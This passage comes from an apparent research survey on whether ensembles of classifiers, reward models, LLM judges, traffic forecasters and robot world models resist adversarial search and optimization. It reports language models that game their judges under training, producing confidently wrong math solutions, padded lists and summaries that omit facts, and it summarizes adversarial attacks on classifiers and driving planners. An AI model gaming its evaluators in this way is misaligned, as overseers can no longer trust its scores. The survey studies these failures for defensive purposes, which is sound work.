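$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_i,g_j)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_\infty \le \delta} \Big(\lVert\nabla L_i(\hat x)\rVert_2 + \lVert\nabla L_j(\hat x)\rVert_2\Big).$$

The first penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it favors perpendicular gradients over opposite ones. Opposite gradients would make the members contradict each other. The second penalty uses an inner search to find the point near each training image where the gradients are longest. Training then shortens the gradients there, which tends to make a network smoother.

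### Transfer between the members

Yang and colleagues compared three of these methods on CIFAR-10, with three members in each ensemble. They attacked one member at a time, using 50 steps and changing each pixel by at most about 8, and tested the images that fooled it on the other two. They used only pictures that all members classified correctly, and counted any wrong label as transfer. With Pang and colleagues' method, 60% to 70% of the images transferred. With Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, more than 80% transferred between two of the members. With DVERGE, only 3% to 6% transferred.

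Those figures are for a favorable setting. When Yang and colleagues trained a five-member ensemble with larger changes to the images than usual, 79% of the images made against the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those made against the fourth fooled the second. They left the cause for future work. *TRS* compared methods using changes of about 10 per pixel, and only DVERGE and the paper's own method achieved low transfer between members.

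Kariyappa and Qureshi tested their ensembles only with adversarial images made against other ensembles. Their training method raised the accuracy of an ensemble of five ResNets from 8.6% to 50.0% under the most harmful of five such attacks, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. These tests are less relevant to a planner, because a planner searches against the ensemble itself.

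### Attacks on the whole ensemble

If 5% of the images that fool one member also fooled each of the other two, and these failures were independent, only about 0.25% of them would fool all three. To test whether an ensemble trained with DVERGE is as safe as this suggests, Yang and colleagues optimized images against the ensemble's averaged output, again with changes of at most about 8 per pixel. The table compares the results with those of two kinds of transferred attack.

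| Members trained with DVERGE | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Attack made against ordinary ensembles | Attack made against other DVERGE ensembles | Attack made against the ensemble itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 91.9% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |

The joint attack removed about 98% of the three-member ensemble's accuracy, even though at most 6% of images had transferred between its members. Low transfer between members therefore does not mean that a joint attack will fail. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found images that each affected all eight vision-language models they were optimized against and almost no others.

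Diversity training made small joint attacks harder. With changes of at most about 2.5 per pixel, an ensemble of eight ordinary members had 2.8% accuracy, while an ensemble of eight members trained with DVERGE had 56.5%. The comparison in *TRS* used 50-step attacks on whole ensembles and included a version of its own method without the smoothness penalty.

| Training method | Accuracy, changes up to about 2.5 | Accuracy, changes up to about 5 |
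|---|---|---|
| Different second choices (Pang and colleagues) | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Different gradients (Kariyappa and Qureshi) | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Different features (DVERGE) | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Perpendicular gradients only (*TRS*) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perpendicular gradients and smoothness (*TRS*) | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The two methods with the lowest transfer also resisted the joint attack best. Measuring transfer is therefore useful for comparing ensembles, but it doesn't reliably show whether any of them is safe. Perpendicular gradients alone gave no protection, as the zigzag example would suggest.

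The protection also depends on how the attack alters the input. On handwritten digits, the full *TRS* method kept 93.0% accuracy when an attack could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. Under the elastic-net attack, which penalizes the total change but sets no fixed limit for any pixel, accuracy fell to 23.3% at one setting and 1.4% at a more aggressive one. The elastic-net attack may have changed some of those digits more than the first attack allowed.

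Adversarial training protected against larger joint attacks better than any of these methods. In Yang and colleagues' tests, three members trained on attacks against the whole ensemble kept 48.2% accuracy with changes of about 8 per pixel, while three DVERGE members kept 2.2%. Combining the two methods raised accuracy on unaltered pictures but lowered it under the larger joint attacks. Yang and colleagues explain that DVERGE spreads weaknesses among the members without removing them, and that the features it adds use capacity that could have gone to robust features.

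### Longer and better searches

Pang and colleagues had also attacked their ensemble as a whole, and reported 48.4% accuracy with changes of at most about 2.5 per pixel. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues suspected that those attacks had stopped too early, since they took only ten steps. They also thought it unlikely that the ensemble was more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, as it had appeared to be. They repeated the attack on the released networks and improved it one change at a time.

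| Attack on the ensemble | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| As originally reported, 10 steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from heavily altered pictures and moves back toward the originals | 5% |
| The second attack repeated on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The networks were the same in every row, so the original result was due more to a weak search than to a strong ensemble.

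The same researchers broke two other ensembles whose members were designed to differ. In one, each member learned a different yes-or-no question about which group of classes a picture belonged to, and the system chose the label whose pattern of answers fit best. Its reported accuracy was 57% against attacks that changed each pixel by about 8. The researchers removed an unstable calculation that had been hiding useful gradients and repeated the attack from several starting points, which reduced accuracy to below 5%. The other ensemble took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. An attack on the plain average of their outputs reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

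### Fooling every member at once

In all of these tests, the attack only had to change the ensemble's combined answer, so the results apply most directly to planners that use the mean score. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports attacks on systems that treat disagreement between members as a warning, which is closer to how the cautious scoring rules work.

The first system classified handwritten digits with one general network and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. For any given digit, the general network and exactly ten specialists could vote. He and colleagues chose a wrong digit $t$ at random for each image and minimized

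$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\sum_{j} L\big(F_j(x'),\, t\big),$$

where the sum covers the eleven networks able to answer $t$, and $c$ sets the balance between a small alteration and a successful one. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, with all eleven networks giving the chosen answer. The alterations were on average 81% larger than those needed to fool a single network. Part of that increase may come from the harder goal, since the figure for the single network appears to be for untargeted attacks.

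They also combined three detectors of adversarial images and rejected an image if any one of them flagged it, which works like the worst-case rule. Images made to evade one detector evaded the other two only 18% and 21% of the time, but the rate was above 90% for some other pairs. An attack that lowered the highest of the three detection scores evaded all three detectors, with alterations 60% larger than those used against an unprotected network.

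The third system ran one classifier on three versions of each picture: the original, one with fewer colors and one with smoothed pixels. It rejected the picture if the three predictions differed too much. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues made adversarial versions of every picture they tried. The three predictions differed less on these than on the unaltered pictures, with an average score of 0.168 compared with 0.225. A stricter threshold would therefore have rejected more ordinary pictures than adversarial ones.

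These ensembles mainly forced the attacker to make larger changes to the input. That matters for images, which have to stay close to an original, but a planner can choose any actions the robot can perform. Requiring larger changes would protect the planner only if the robot couldn't perform the plans that fool every member, or if those plans were too rare for the search to find.

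## Reward models and judges combined into ensembles

An attack on a classifier searches for a wrong answer, whereas a planner searches only for a high score. Training a language model is closer to planning, because it also optimizes outputs for a learned model's score. Several groups have tested whether combining scores from multiple models stops the optimizer from exploiting the models' errors.

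### Optimizing a language model for a learned score

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$ that should be higher for better answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use the standard assumption that people's preference depends only on the difference between the two scores:

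$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

A model therefore fits the data equally well if a constant is added to all of its scores for one prompt. If one ensemble member's scores for a prompt were all lower by some arbitrary amount, that member would always determine the worst-case score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centered on zero.

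There are two common ways to use a reward model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward, much like a planner that draws a single round of random candidates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead changes the language model itself. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0),$$

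where the KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities of the trained model $\pi$ have moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$. A smaller $\beta$ allows the optimizer to move further. RLHF resembles CEM in that each update makes high-scoring outputs more common in the next round. Some systems replace the reward model with a judge, a general language model that a prompt instructs to grade answers.

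### Different pretraining or only different fine-tuning

Reward models are usually made by pretraining a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tuning it to score answers. Eisenstein and colleagues tested which of these stages has to differ between models for an ensemble to be useful. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

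On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, but they differed more on outputs that an optimizer had selected. In one test, a reward model of the largest size selected the summary it scored highest from 64 summaries of a Reddit post. A randomly drawn summary scored 0.67 on average. The selected summary scored 2.88 under the model that selected it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. The gain over a random summary was therefore 89% as large under models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large under models with different pretraining. Some of this remaining gain is real quality and some may be error that all the models share, but these scores cannot separate the two.

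Ensembles of five also did better when their members differed in pretraining. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected output to an output of the original language model. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| Reward models used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% | 80.5% |
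| Five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The benefit was larger under RLHF with the smallest reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues cut $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 on the summary task, quality fell by 1.39 with a single reward model, by 0.92 with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and by 0.45 with one whose members differed in pretraining. This suggests that the optimizer was exploiting errors in every case. These figures may be too favorable because the larger model that measured quality was trained on the same human preferences. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those preferences showed more exploitation.

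The cautious scoring rules added little over the mean. With the largest models and different pretraining, the mean reached the 90.0% in the table, the mean minus the standard deviation reached 89.5%, and the worst-case rule reached 88.3%. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller models on the summary task.

Some faults persisted in every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues trained one language model against an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining and others against the ensemble's individual members, then compared the language models' behavior.

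- On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists. After training, the share rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

The last habit makes sense because a summary that states less contains fewer errors. In most of these cases, separate searches against different members ended with the same fault, so searching against all of them together did nothing to prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A planner that tries unusual actions could cause the same problem in an ensemble of world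 models.

### Long training against several judges

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They could check the model's true accuracy at every stage, but the training never used the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge answers "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct. At first the language model judged its own work, and its true accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed.

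They then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model in training and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Because the rewards are logarithms of probabilities, one low probability reduces the score more than it would in an ordinary mean. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0.0001, the score is the same as if all four had given it 0.1. Even so, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with one judge, because the model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges scored highly.

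One of the exploitative solutions is for a problem about a customer who has ordered \$15 of food and needs \$18 for free delivery. The solution states the answer, 12, before calculating anything. It then gives the cost of the order as \$18 and writes "18 - 18 + 12 = 12". Other solutions repeat the final answer many times or insist that it is the only logical conclusion. Judges that tend to agree with confident statements would all accept such text, even if they differ in other ways.

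This experiment is less clean than a search against fixed models because one of the four judges changed during training, although the other three were fixed. Rentschler and Roberts also found a remedy. When they showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The language model could not distinguish these problems from the others, so a trick that worked only on a judge without the answer would sometimes have earned a very low reward.

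Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the untrained model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, a Llama model refused to answer 98% of new questions about former capitals it had known.

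A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the two models trained on that vote refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Voting did not help because the judges doubted the same answers. When one of four judges from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also did 76% to 88% of the time. Optimization also magnified the shared error. The Llama model refused most of the former capitals its own judge would have accepted.

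### How many independent judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much an ensemble gains from averaging when its members' errors are correlated. Suppose each of $J$ judges has an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ over the candidates, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. If every judge's error consists of a shared part and an independent individual part, as described earlier, $\rho$ is the proportion of the variance that is shared. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $J^2$:

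$$v = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

Independent judges would have $v = \sigma^2/J$. The ensemble is therefore worth as many independent judges as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Five judges with a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$ are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above $1/\rho$, or about 1.7. The earlier formula for the strength of a joint attack has the same form, with the cosine between the gradients in place of $\rho$.

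The expected disagreement among the judges is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$. The sum of this disagreement and $v$ is always $\sigma^2$, so for judges of a given accuracy, lower expected disagreement means a larger error in the mean. With $\sigma = 1$ and five judges, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.6 lowers the expected disagreement from 0.80 to 0.32 and raises $v$ from 0.20 to 0.68.

Three studies measured the correlation for real judges by comparing their verdicts with reference answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. The last three rows of the table come from the same 400 pairs of responses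 in this study.

| Judges | Number | Correlation $\rho$ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

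The three frontier judges came from different companies and were right 92% of the time on average, but they tended to err together. On a second dataset, the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Frontier and open-weight judges shared few errors (the average correlation was 0.07), so mixing them raised the effective number. Adding the five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on the first dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the second. But the three frontier judges in the table reached 93.3% on the first dataset, although their effective number was only 1.4. A high effective number shows that averaging removes much of the members' error, but the members may have had more error to begin with.

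In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds, errors are probably correlated at least as strongly as within a family, although Hossain and colleagues found correlations of only 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges they trained from different seeds.

Kohli also found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was correct on 72.0% of all items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this kind of gap, even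 with access to the correct answers.

### Measuring a shared error from outside

Computing any of these correlations requires reference answers. The judges' scores alone are not enough because, as shown earlier, the same scores fit many different combinations of true quality and shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that this remains true even if more candidates are scored or each judge's errors are assumed to average zero.

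An imperfect reference creates the opposite problem. If the reference contains independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, that noise affects every judge's measured error equally, so it looks like a shared error. Suppose the judges' true errors are independent with variance 1, and $\tau^2$ is also 1. The measured correlation is then 0.5, and five independent judges appear to be worth only 1.7. This may affect Kohli's figures, because the reference there is the majority opinion of 100 people on sentences, many of them ambiguous.

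Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors solve this problem. Their method measures the errors against each reference separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels the references' noise. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.626, while the two-reference method gave 0.623. However, good references are hard to find. When they compared two reward models from different families on open-ended questions, the models' rankings of the answers had a correlation of −0.21.

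Only some shared errors affect a search. If all members overrate every plan by 5, the best plan still comes first. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much shared error is harmless in this way in a different setting, by comparing real surveys with the answers of six language models that simulated respondents from 12 countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance. About two thirds of the shared part was the same in every country, so only the rest affected comparisons between countries.

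Zerhoudi then used human responses from seven of the countries to estimate the constant part for each question and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, while the disagreement among the models did not change. Results from executed plans could correct world models in a similar way, but only for errors that recur in the new plans.

### How far the best candidate is overrated

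Since a search does not select a typical candidate, Afrin and Shihab also bound the error on the winner. Let $K$ now stand for the number of candidates rather than the size of CEM's elite set, and let $z_k$ be the ensemble's mean error on candidate $k$. They assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$, in the sense that for every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{t z_k} \le e^{t^2 v/2}.$$

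The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the $K$ errors, and the exponential of the largest is at most the sum of all the exponentials. So for any positive $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{t z_k} \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overrating of the winner}] \;\le\; \sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

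The table applies this to Gaussian errors with $\sigma = 1$.

| Candidates $K$ | One judge | Five judges, $\rho = 0$ | Five judges, $\rho = 0.6$ | Unlimited judges, $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 0.96 | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 1.66 | 3.07 | 2.88 |
| 9,000 | 4.27 | 1.91 | 3.52 | 3.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 2.35 | 4.33 | 4.07 |

With 1,000 candidates, five independent judges lower the bound from 3.72 to 1.66. Five judges with a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$ lower it only to 3.07, and adding more such judges can't bring it below 2.88. The bound grows slowly with the size of the search, rising by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ from 1,000 candidates to a million. To offset that increase, an ensemble would need twice the effective number of judges. Doubling the number of independent judges would achieve this, but at $\rho = 0.6$ five judges already have an effective number of 1.5,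 and adding more can't raise it above 1.7.

The average overrating can be well below the bound. For 1,000 independent Gaussian errors with variance 1, the largest is 3.24 on average, a little below the bound of 3.72. The winner's error is usually smaller still, because true quality also affects which candidate wins. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, where true quality varied as much as each judge's error, the average overrating was never more than 56% of the bound. The average overrating comes closer to the bound when the candidates differ little in true quality, because the errors then decide which one wins.

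Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models from three families on mathematics problems, with up to 32 candidate answers per problem from a small language model. Compared with the average single model, the mean of all five overrated the winning answer less and picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. With 32 candidates, the ensemble picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. The worst-case rule, a disagreement penalty and three other rules did not pick clearly better answers than the mean.

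### Where a planner may break the assumptions

The bound requires scores on a common scale, errors that average zero over the candidates, and a $v$ large enough to cover the rare large errors, but the candidates' errors need not be independent of one another. The ordinary variance may be far too small to use as $v$. Suppose all the models overrate the same 1% of plans by 10 points and score the rest exactly. The variance of the error is about 1, and using that as $v$ gives a bound of 3.7 for 1,000 candidates. But 1,000 random plans almost certainly include several that the models overrate by 10 points. To satisfy the assumption, $v$ would have to be about 10.7, which would raise the bound to about 12.

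Afrin and Shihab derived a second bound that needs only a known score range and a measured variance. With 80 test problems, it was too loose to be useful in any of the 855 combinations of models, rules and search sizes they tried. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

A search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates can also break the assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove that the first bound still holds for such a search if, given everything it has seen so far, each new candidate's error averages zero and the same limit on large errors still applies. They warn that repeatedly training a language model against its judges can violate this condition by moving the model toward answers on which the judges are wrong.

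CEM probably violates it too. Suppose five world models have Gaussian errors with $\rho = 0.6$, so that $v$ is 0.68, and all the plans are equally good. CEM draws 300 plans and keeps the 30 with the best scores. Since only the errors differ, these 30 are overrated by about 1.45 on average. The next 300 plans resemble them, and similar plans tend to have similar errors. If the new plans inherit half of the error, they are overrated by about 0.7 on average, instead of zero, before the next selection. This repeats for up to 30 rounds. The figure of 3.52 for 9,000 candidates applies to plans drawn without this feedback, so it does not limit how far CEM's final plan may be overrated.

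## Transfer between motion forecasters and between robot world models

Forecasters of road traffic are closer to world models than reward models and judges are, because they predict what will happen next instead of scoring existing text. A self-driving car uses a forecaster to predict the paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians over the next few seconds from their last few seconds of movement. The input an attacker manipulates is therefore a path, like a plan, but it is another road user's past path and not the car's own future one.

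### Forecasts of road traffic

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked the forecasters FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++. In their scenario, an attacker drives near a self-driving car along a slightly unusual path that makes the forecast wrong. In one simulated case, the attacker's car drove straight ahead in the next lane, but GRIP++ predicted that it would cut in. The self-driving car's planning software would have braked at 12 m/s², harder than its limit for normal driving.

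The attack could move each past position by at most a meter and had to keep speeds and accelerations within the range of ordinary traffic. On the dataset used for the transfer tests, it still more than tripled the average distance between the forecast and the actual path. Each past path had only six positions, or 12 numbers. A search that used only the forecaster's outputs, with 10 candidates per round and at most 100 rounds, increased the error about as much as one that used derivatives. A search can therefore exploit a model even when it has few numbers to adjust, as is often the case in planning.

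To measure transfer, Zhang and colleagues compared the target's error with the source's error on the same altered path. They used six measures of error: the average distance from the actual path, the distance at the last predicted moment, and the average deviation to the left, to the right, forward and backward. If $x_m$ is the path optimized against source $s$ for measure $m$, and $E_m(f, x)$ is the error of forecaster $f$ on path $x$, the transfer score for target $t$ is

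$$T_{s \to t} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{m=1}^{6} \frac{E_m(t, x_m)}{E_m(s, x_m)}.$$

| Forecaster tested | Path optimized against FQA | Path optimized against GRIP++ | Path optimized against Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

Transfer depended much more on the target model than on the source model. FQA predicts mainly from the last two positions, while Trajectron++ also uses physical quantities such as velocity. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a path optimized against a forecaster with fewer inputs cannot fully mislead one with more inputs.

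The lower scores overstate the transfer, because a forecaster makes errors even without an attack. GRIP++ was off by 1.97 meters on average on unaltered paths and by 7.14 meters under a direct attack. A second forecaster that had the same ordinary errors and ignored the alteration would still score 28% on this measure, and about 10% averaged over all six. Trajectron++ is more accurate on unaltered paths, so its score if the alteration had no effect would be somewhat lower, but 15.5% is still not far above that.

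Zhang and colleagues also report that 90.25% of the transferred paths raised the target's error. This figure counts increases of any size, and they did not compare it with the effect of random alterations. Almost any change to the input may make an accurate forecaster worse. More importantly for an ensemble, both forecasters' errors can rise while their forecasts disagree, for example if one predicts a swerve to the left and the other a swerve to the right. Four of the six measures depend on direction, so the transfer score contains some information about whether the forecasters err the same way, but how much cannot be determined from the average over all six.

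The three forecasters have different architectures and share no encoder, but they were trained on the same recordings. The altered paths often switched between speeding up and slowing down, which is rare in normal driving, so the recordings contained few examples of such movement.

### Pedestrians and a forecaster with a built-in rule

An earlier study of pedestrians, *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021), looked for a more specific mistake. It altered one person's past positions until a forecaster predicted that this person would collide with someone, defined as coming within 20 centimeters of them. The attack could move each position by up to 20 centimeters, but it needed only 3 to 6 centimeters on average.

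The researchers tested transfer between four neural networks trained on the same data. They also tested social forces, a physics-based model that treats pedestrians as repelling one another. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each forecaster predicted a collision.

| Forecaster tested | No attack | Attack made against S-LSTM | Attack made against S-Att | Attack made against S-GAN | Attack made against D-Pool |
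|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 68.3% |
| S-Att | 9.4% | 53.0% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 70.0% |
| S-GAN | 13.9% | 40.8% | 59.7% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Social forces | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

Transfer between the learned forecasters was high, and paths made against S-LSTM misled D-Pool as often as paths made against D-Pool did. Random noise several times larger than the adversarial changes produced collisions in only 17.6% of D-Pool's forecasts, so the effect depends on optimizing the changes. Transfer here is closer to targeted transfer than a shared rise in error would be, because both forecasters wrongly predict the same kind of event. The predicted collisions may still involve different people or happen at different moments.

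As with the image classifiers, transfer was sometimes stronger in one direction. Attacks designed against S-GAN produced collisions in 85.1% of S-LSTM's forecasts, but attacks designed against S-LSTM produced them in only 40.8% of S-GAN's.

The social forces model almost never predicted a collision, so in an ensemble it would have disagreed with the learned forecasters in nearly every case where adversarial inputs caused them to make errors. But this test covers only the error that the model's repulsion rule is meant to prevent, and the model is less accurate overall than the learned forecasters. It would probably also miss a real collision, since it so rarely predicts any. An ensemble member built on different principles can therefore help detect a particular shared error even if it is unreliable for evaluating plans in general.

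Saadatnejad and colleagues suggest that the learned forecasters fail together because they have no built-in rule that people avoid each other and because their limited training data leave out many possible movements. Training another copy from a new random seed would not add the rule or the missing data.

### Driving planners with different encoders

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) found much less transfer. It tested attacks on four driving planners that take camera images as input. Each planner uses a neural network to score a fixed list of candidate paths, then drives the one with the highest score. The attack alters the image so that an unsafe path scores highest.

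Three of the planners, GTRS-DP, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, belong to one family. They use the same type of image encoder, the same image preprocessing, and the same module for turning images into a top-down map of the surroundings. The fourth, DiffusionDrive, has a different encoder with half the resolution in each direction. For each planner, the researchers optimized a single alteration of the front camera's image over several driving scenes, then added it unchanged to every frame that the other three planners received.

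Bouzidi and colleagues describe transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners as near zero, but give no figures. Transfer within the GTRS family was partial. The alteration made against GTRS-DP lowered the driving score of GTRS-Dense from 0.86 to 0.78, while a direct attack lowered it to 0.57. The alteration made against GTRS-Dense lowered the score of GTRS-DP from 0.87 to 0.81, while a direct attack lowered it to 0.09.

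These experiments also show that a high attack success rate can mean little. The study counts any drop in score as a success, and by that measure both of these transferred attacks succeeded 100% of the time. In another test, on a single drive, a patch of random texture also had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, although the planner's average score and collision rate did not change. Zhang and colleagues' 90.25% figure has the same weakness.

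The near-zero result may reflect the attack more than the planners. Resizing an image can destroy a fine pattern made for another resolution, and the researchers expect better transfer from attacks that use random resizing or optimize against several planners at once. Newer attacks on image classifiers transferred far better than older ones between the same networks, and a joint search can succeed where transfer fails. So these results don't establish that combining DiffusionDrive with a GTRS planner would protect against a search that uses both.

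The traffic and pedestrian forecasters also differ in architecture, yet they shared many more errors than the driving planners did. One possible reason is that every forecaster receives an altered path as the same few coordinates, whereas each driving planner first resizes and encodes its images in its own way. Every world model in an ensemble also receives a sequence of actions as the same few numbers, so in this respect the forecasters may be the better guide to planning with world models.

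### Changing what a model sees and choosing what it does

The remaining studies attack world models that control robots, and all of them alter observations, whereas a planner chooses actions. Let $f(o, a)$ be the future that a world model predicts from observation $o$ and actions $a$. The attacker changes $o$ but not the real situation, so the model predicts from a false observation. The planner receives a true observation and changes $a$, which also changes what will really happen.

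A model can be fragile to changes in camera images but reliable when given different plans, or the reverse. The camera images in one of the robot benchmarks below contain about 300,000 numbers, while a plan may have a few hundred or fewer. These attacks also try to make the robot fail, whereas a planner looks for actions that the model predicts will succeed. An altered image that makes two robots drop a cup therefore doesn't show that their world models would both predict success for the same bad plan.

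The robots in these studies also use a network that outputs actions directly, rather than searching through plans. The world model helps train that network or gives it predictions. The experiments can show whether separately trained models share weaknesses in perception, which is one possible source of shared error for a planner.

### Agents with a common design or a common starting point

A Dreamer-type agent learns a world model and then trains its behavior on rollouts inside it. In June 2026, Zhang, Tan and colleagues compared four such agents in *ARB4WM*. The agents had the same overall design, size and training budget, and differed mainly in the part of the training loss that shapes their latent states. The researchers tested transfer on one simulated task, in which an arm must reach a target.

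The study measured the drop in each agent's performance as 1 minus its average return over several sizes of alteration, with return expressed as a share of the maximum. Attacks against Dreamer-InfoNCE gave an average drop of 0.76 to 0.77 in the other three agents, and attacks against the original Dreamer gave 0.55 to 0.56. The study has no random-noise comparison for this test. Averaged over ten tasks from the same suite, random noise produced drops of 0.18 to 0.40 on a similar measure, some of which comes from imperfect performance without any attack. The transferred attacks probably did more than noise, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single task.

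Of the five attack objectives compared, the two that transferred best were one that made the agent undervalue its situation and one that made its choice of action more random. The one that transferred worst widened the gap between the latent state the world model predicted and the one it inferred from the new image. That objective is the closest of the five to an error in the world model's forecasts, so the strongest evidence of transfer concerns other parts of the agent. It was also comparatively weak when aimed directly at an agent, and was the most harmful objective in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task. This weakness may be enough to explain its poor transfer.

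*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, July 2026) tests models with even more in common. It attacks three variants of a world-action model, which learns to predict both a robot's next actions and the future they lead to. One variant outputs only actions when in use, one predicts the actions and the future together, and one predicts the future first and derives the actions from it. All three started from the same pretrained video model. The paper tests transfer on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

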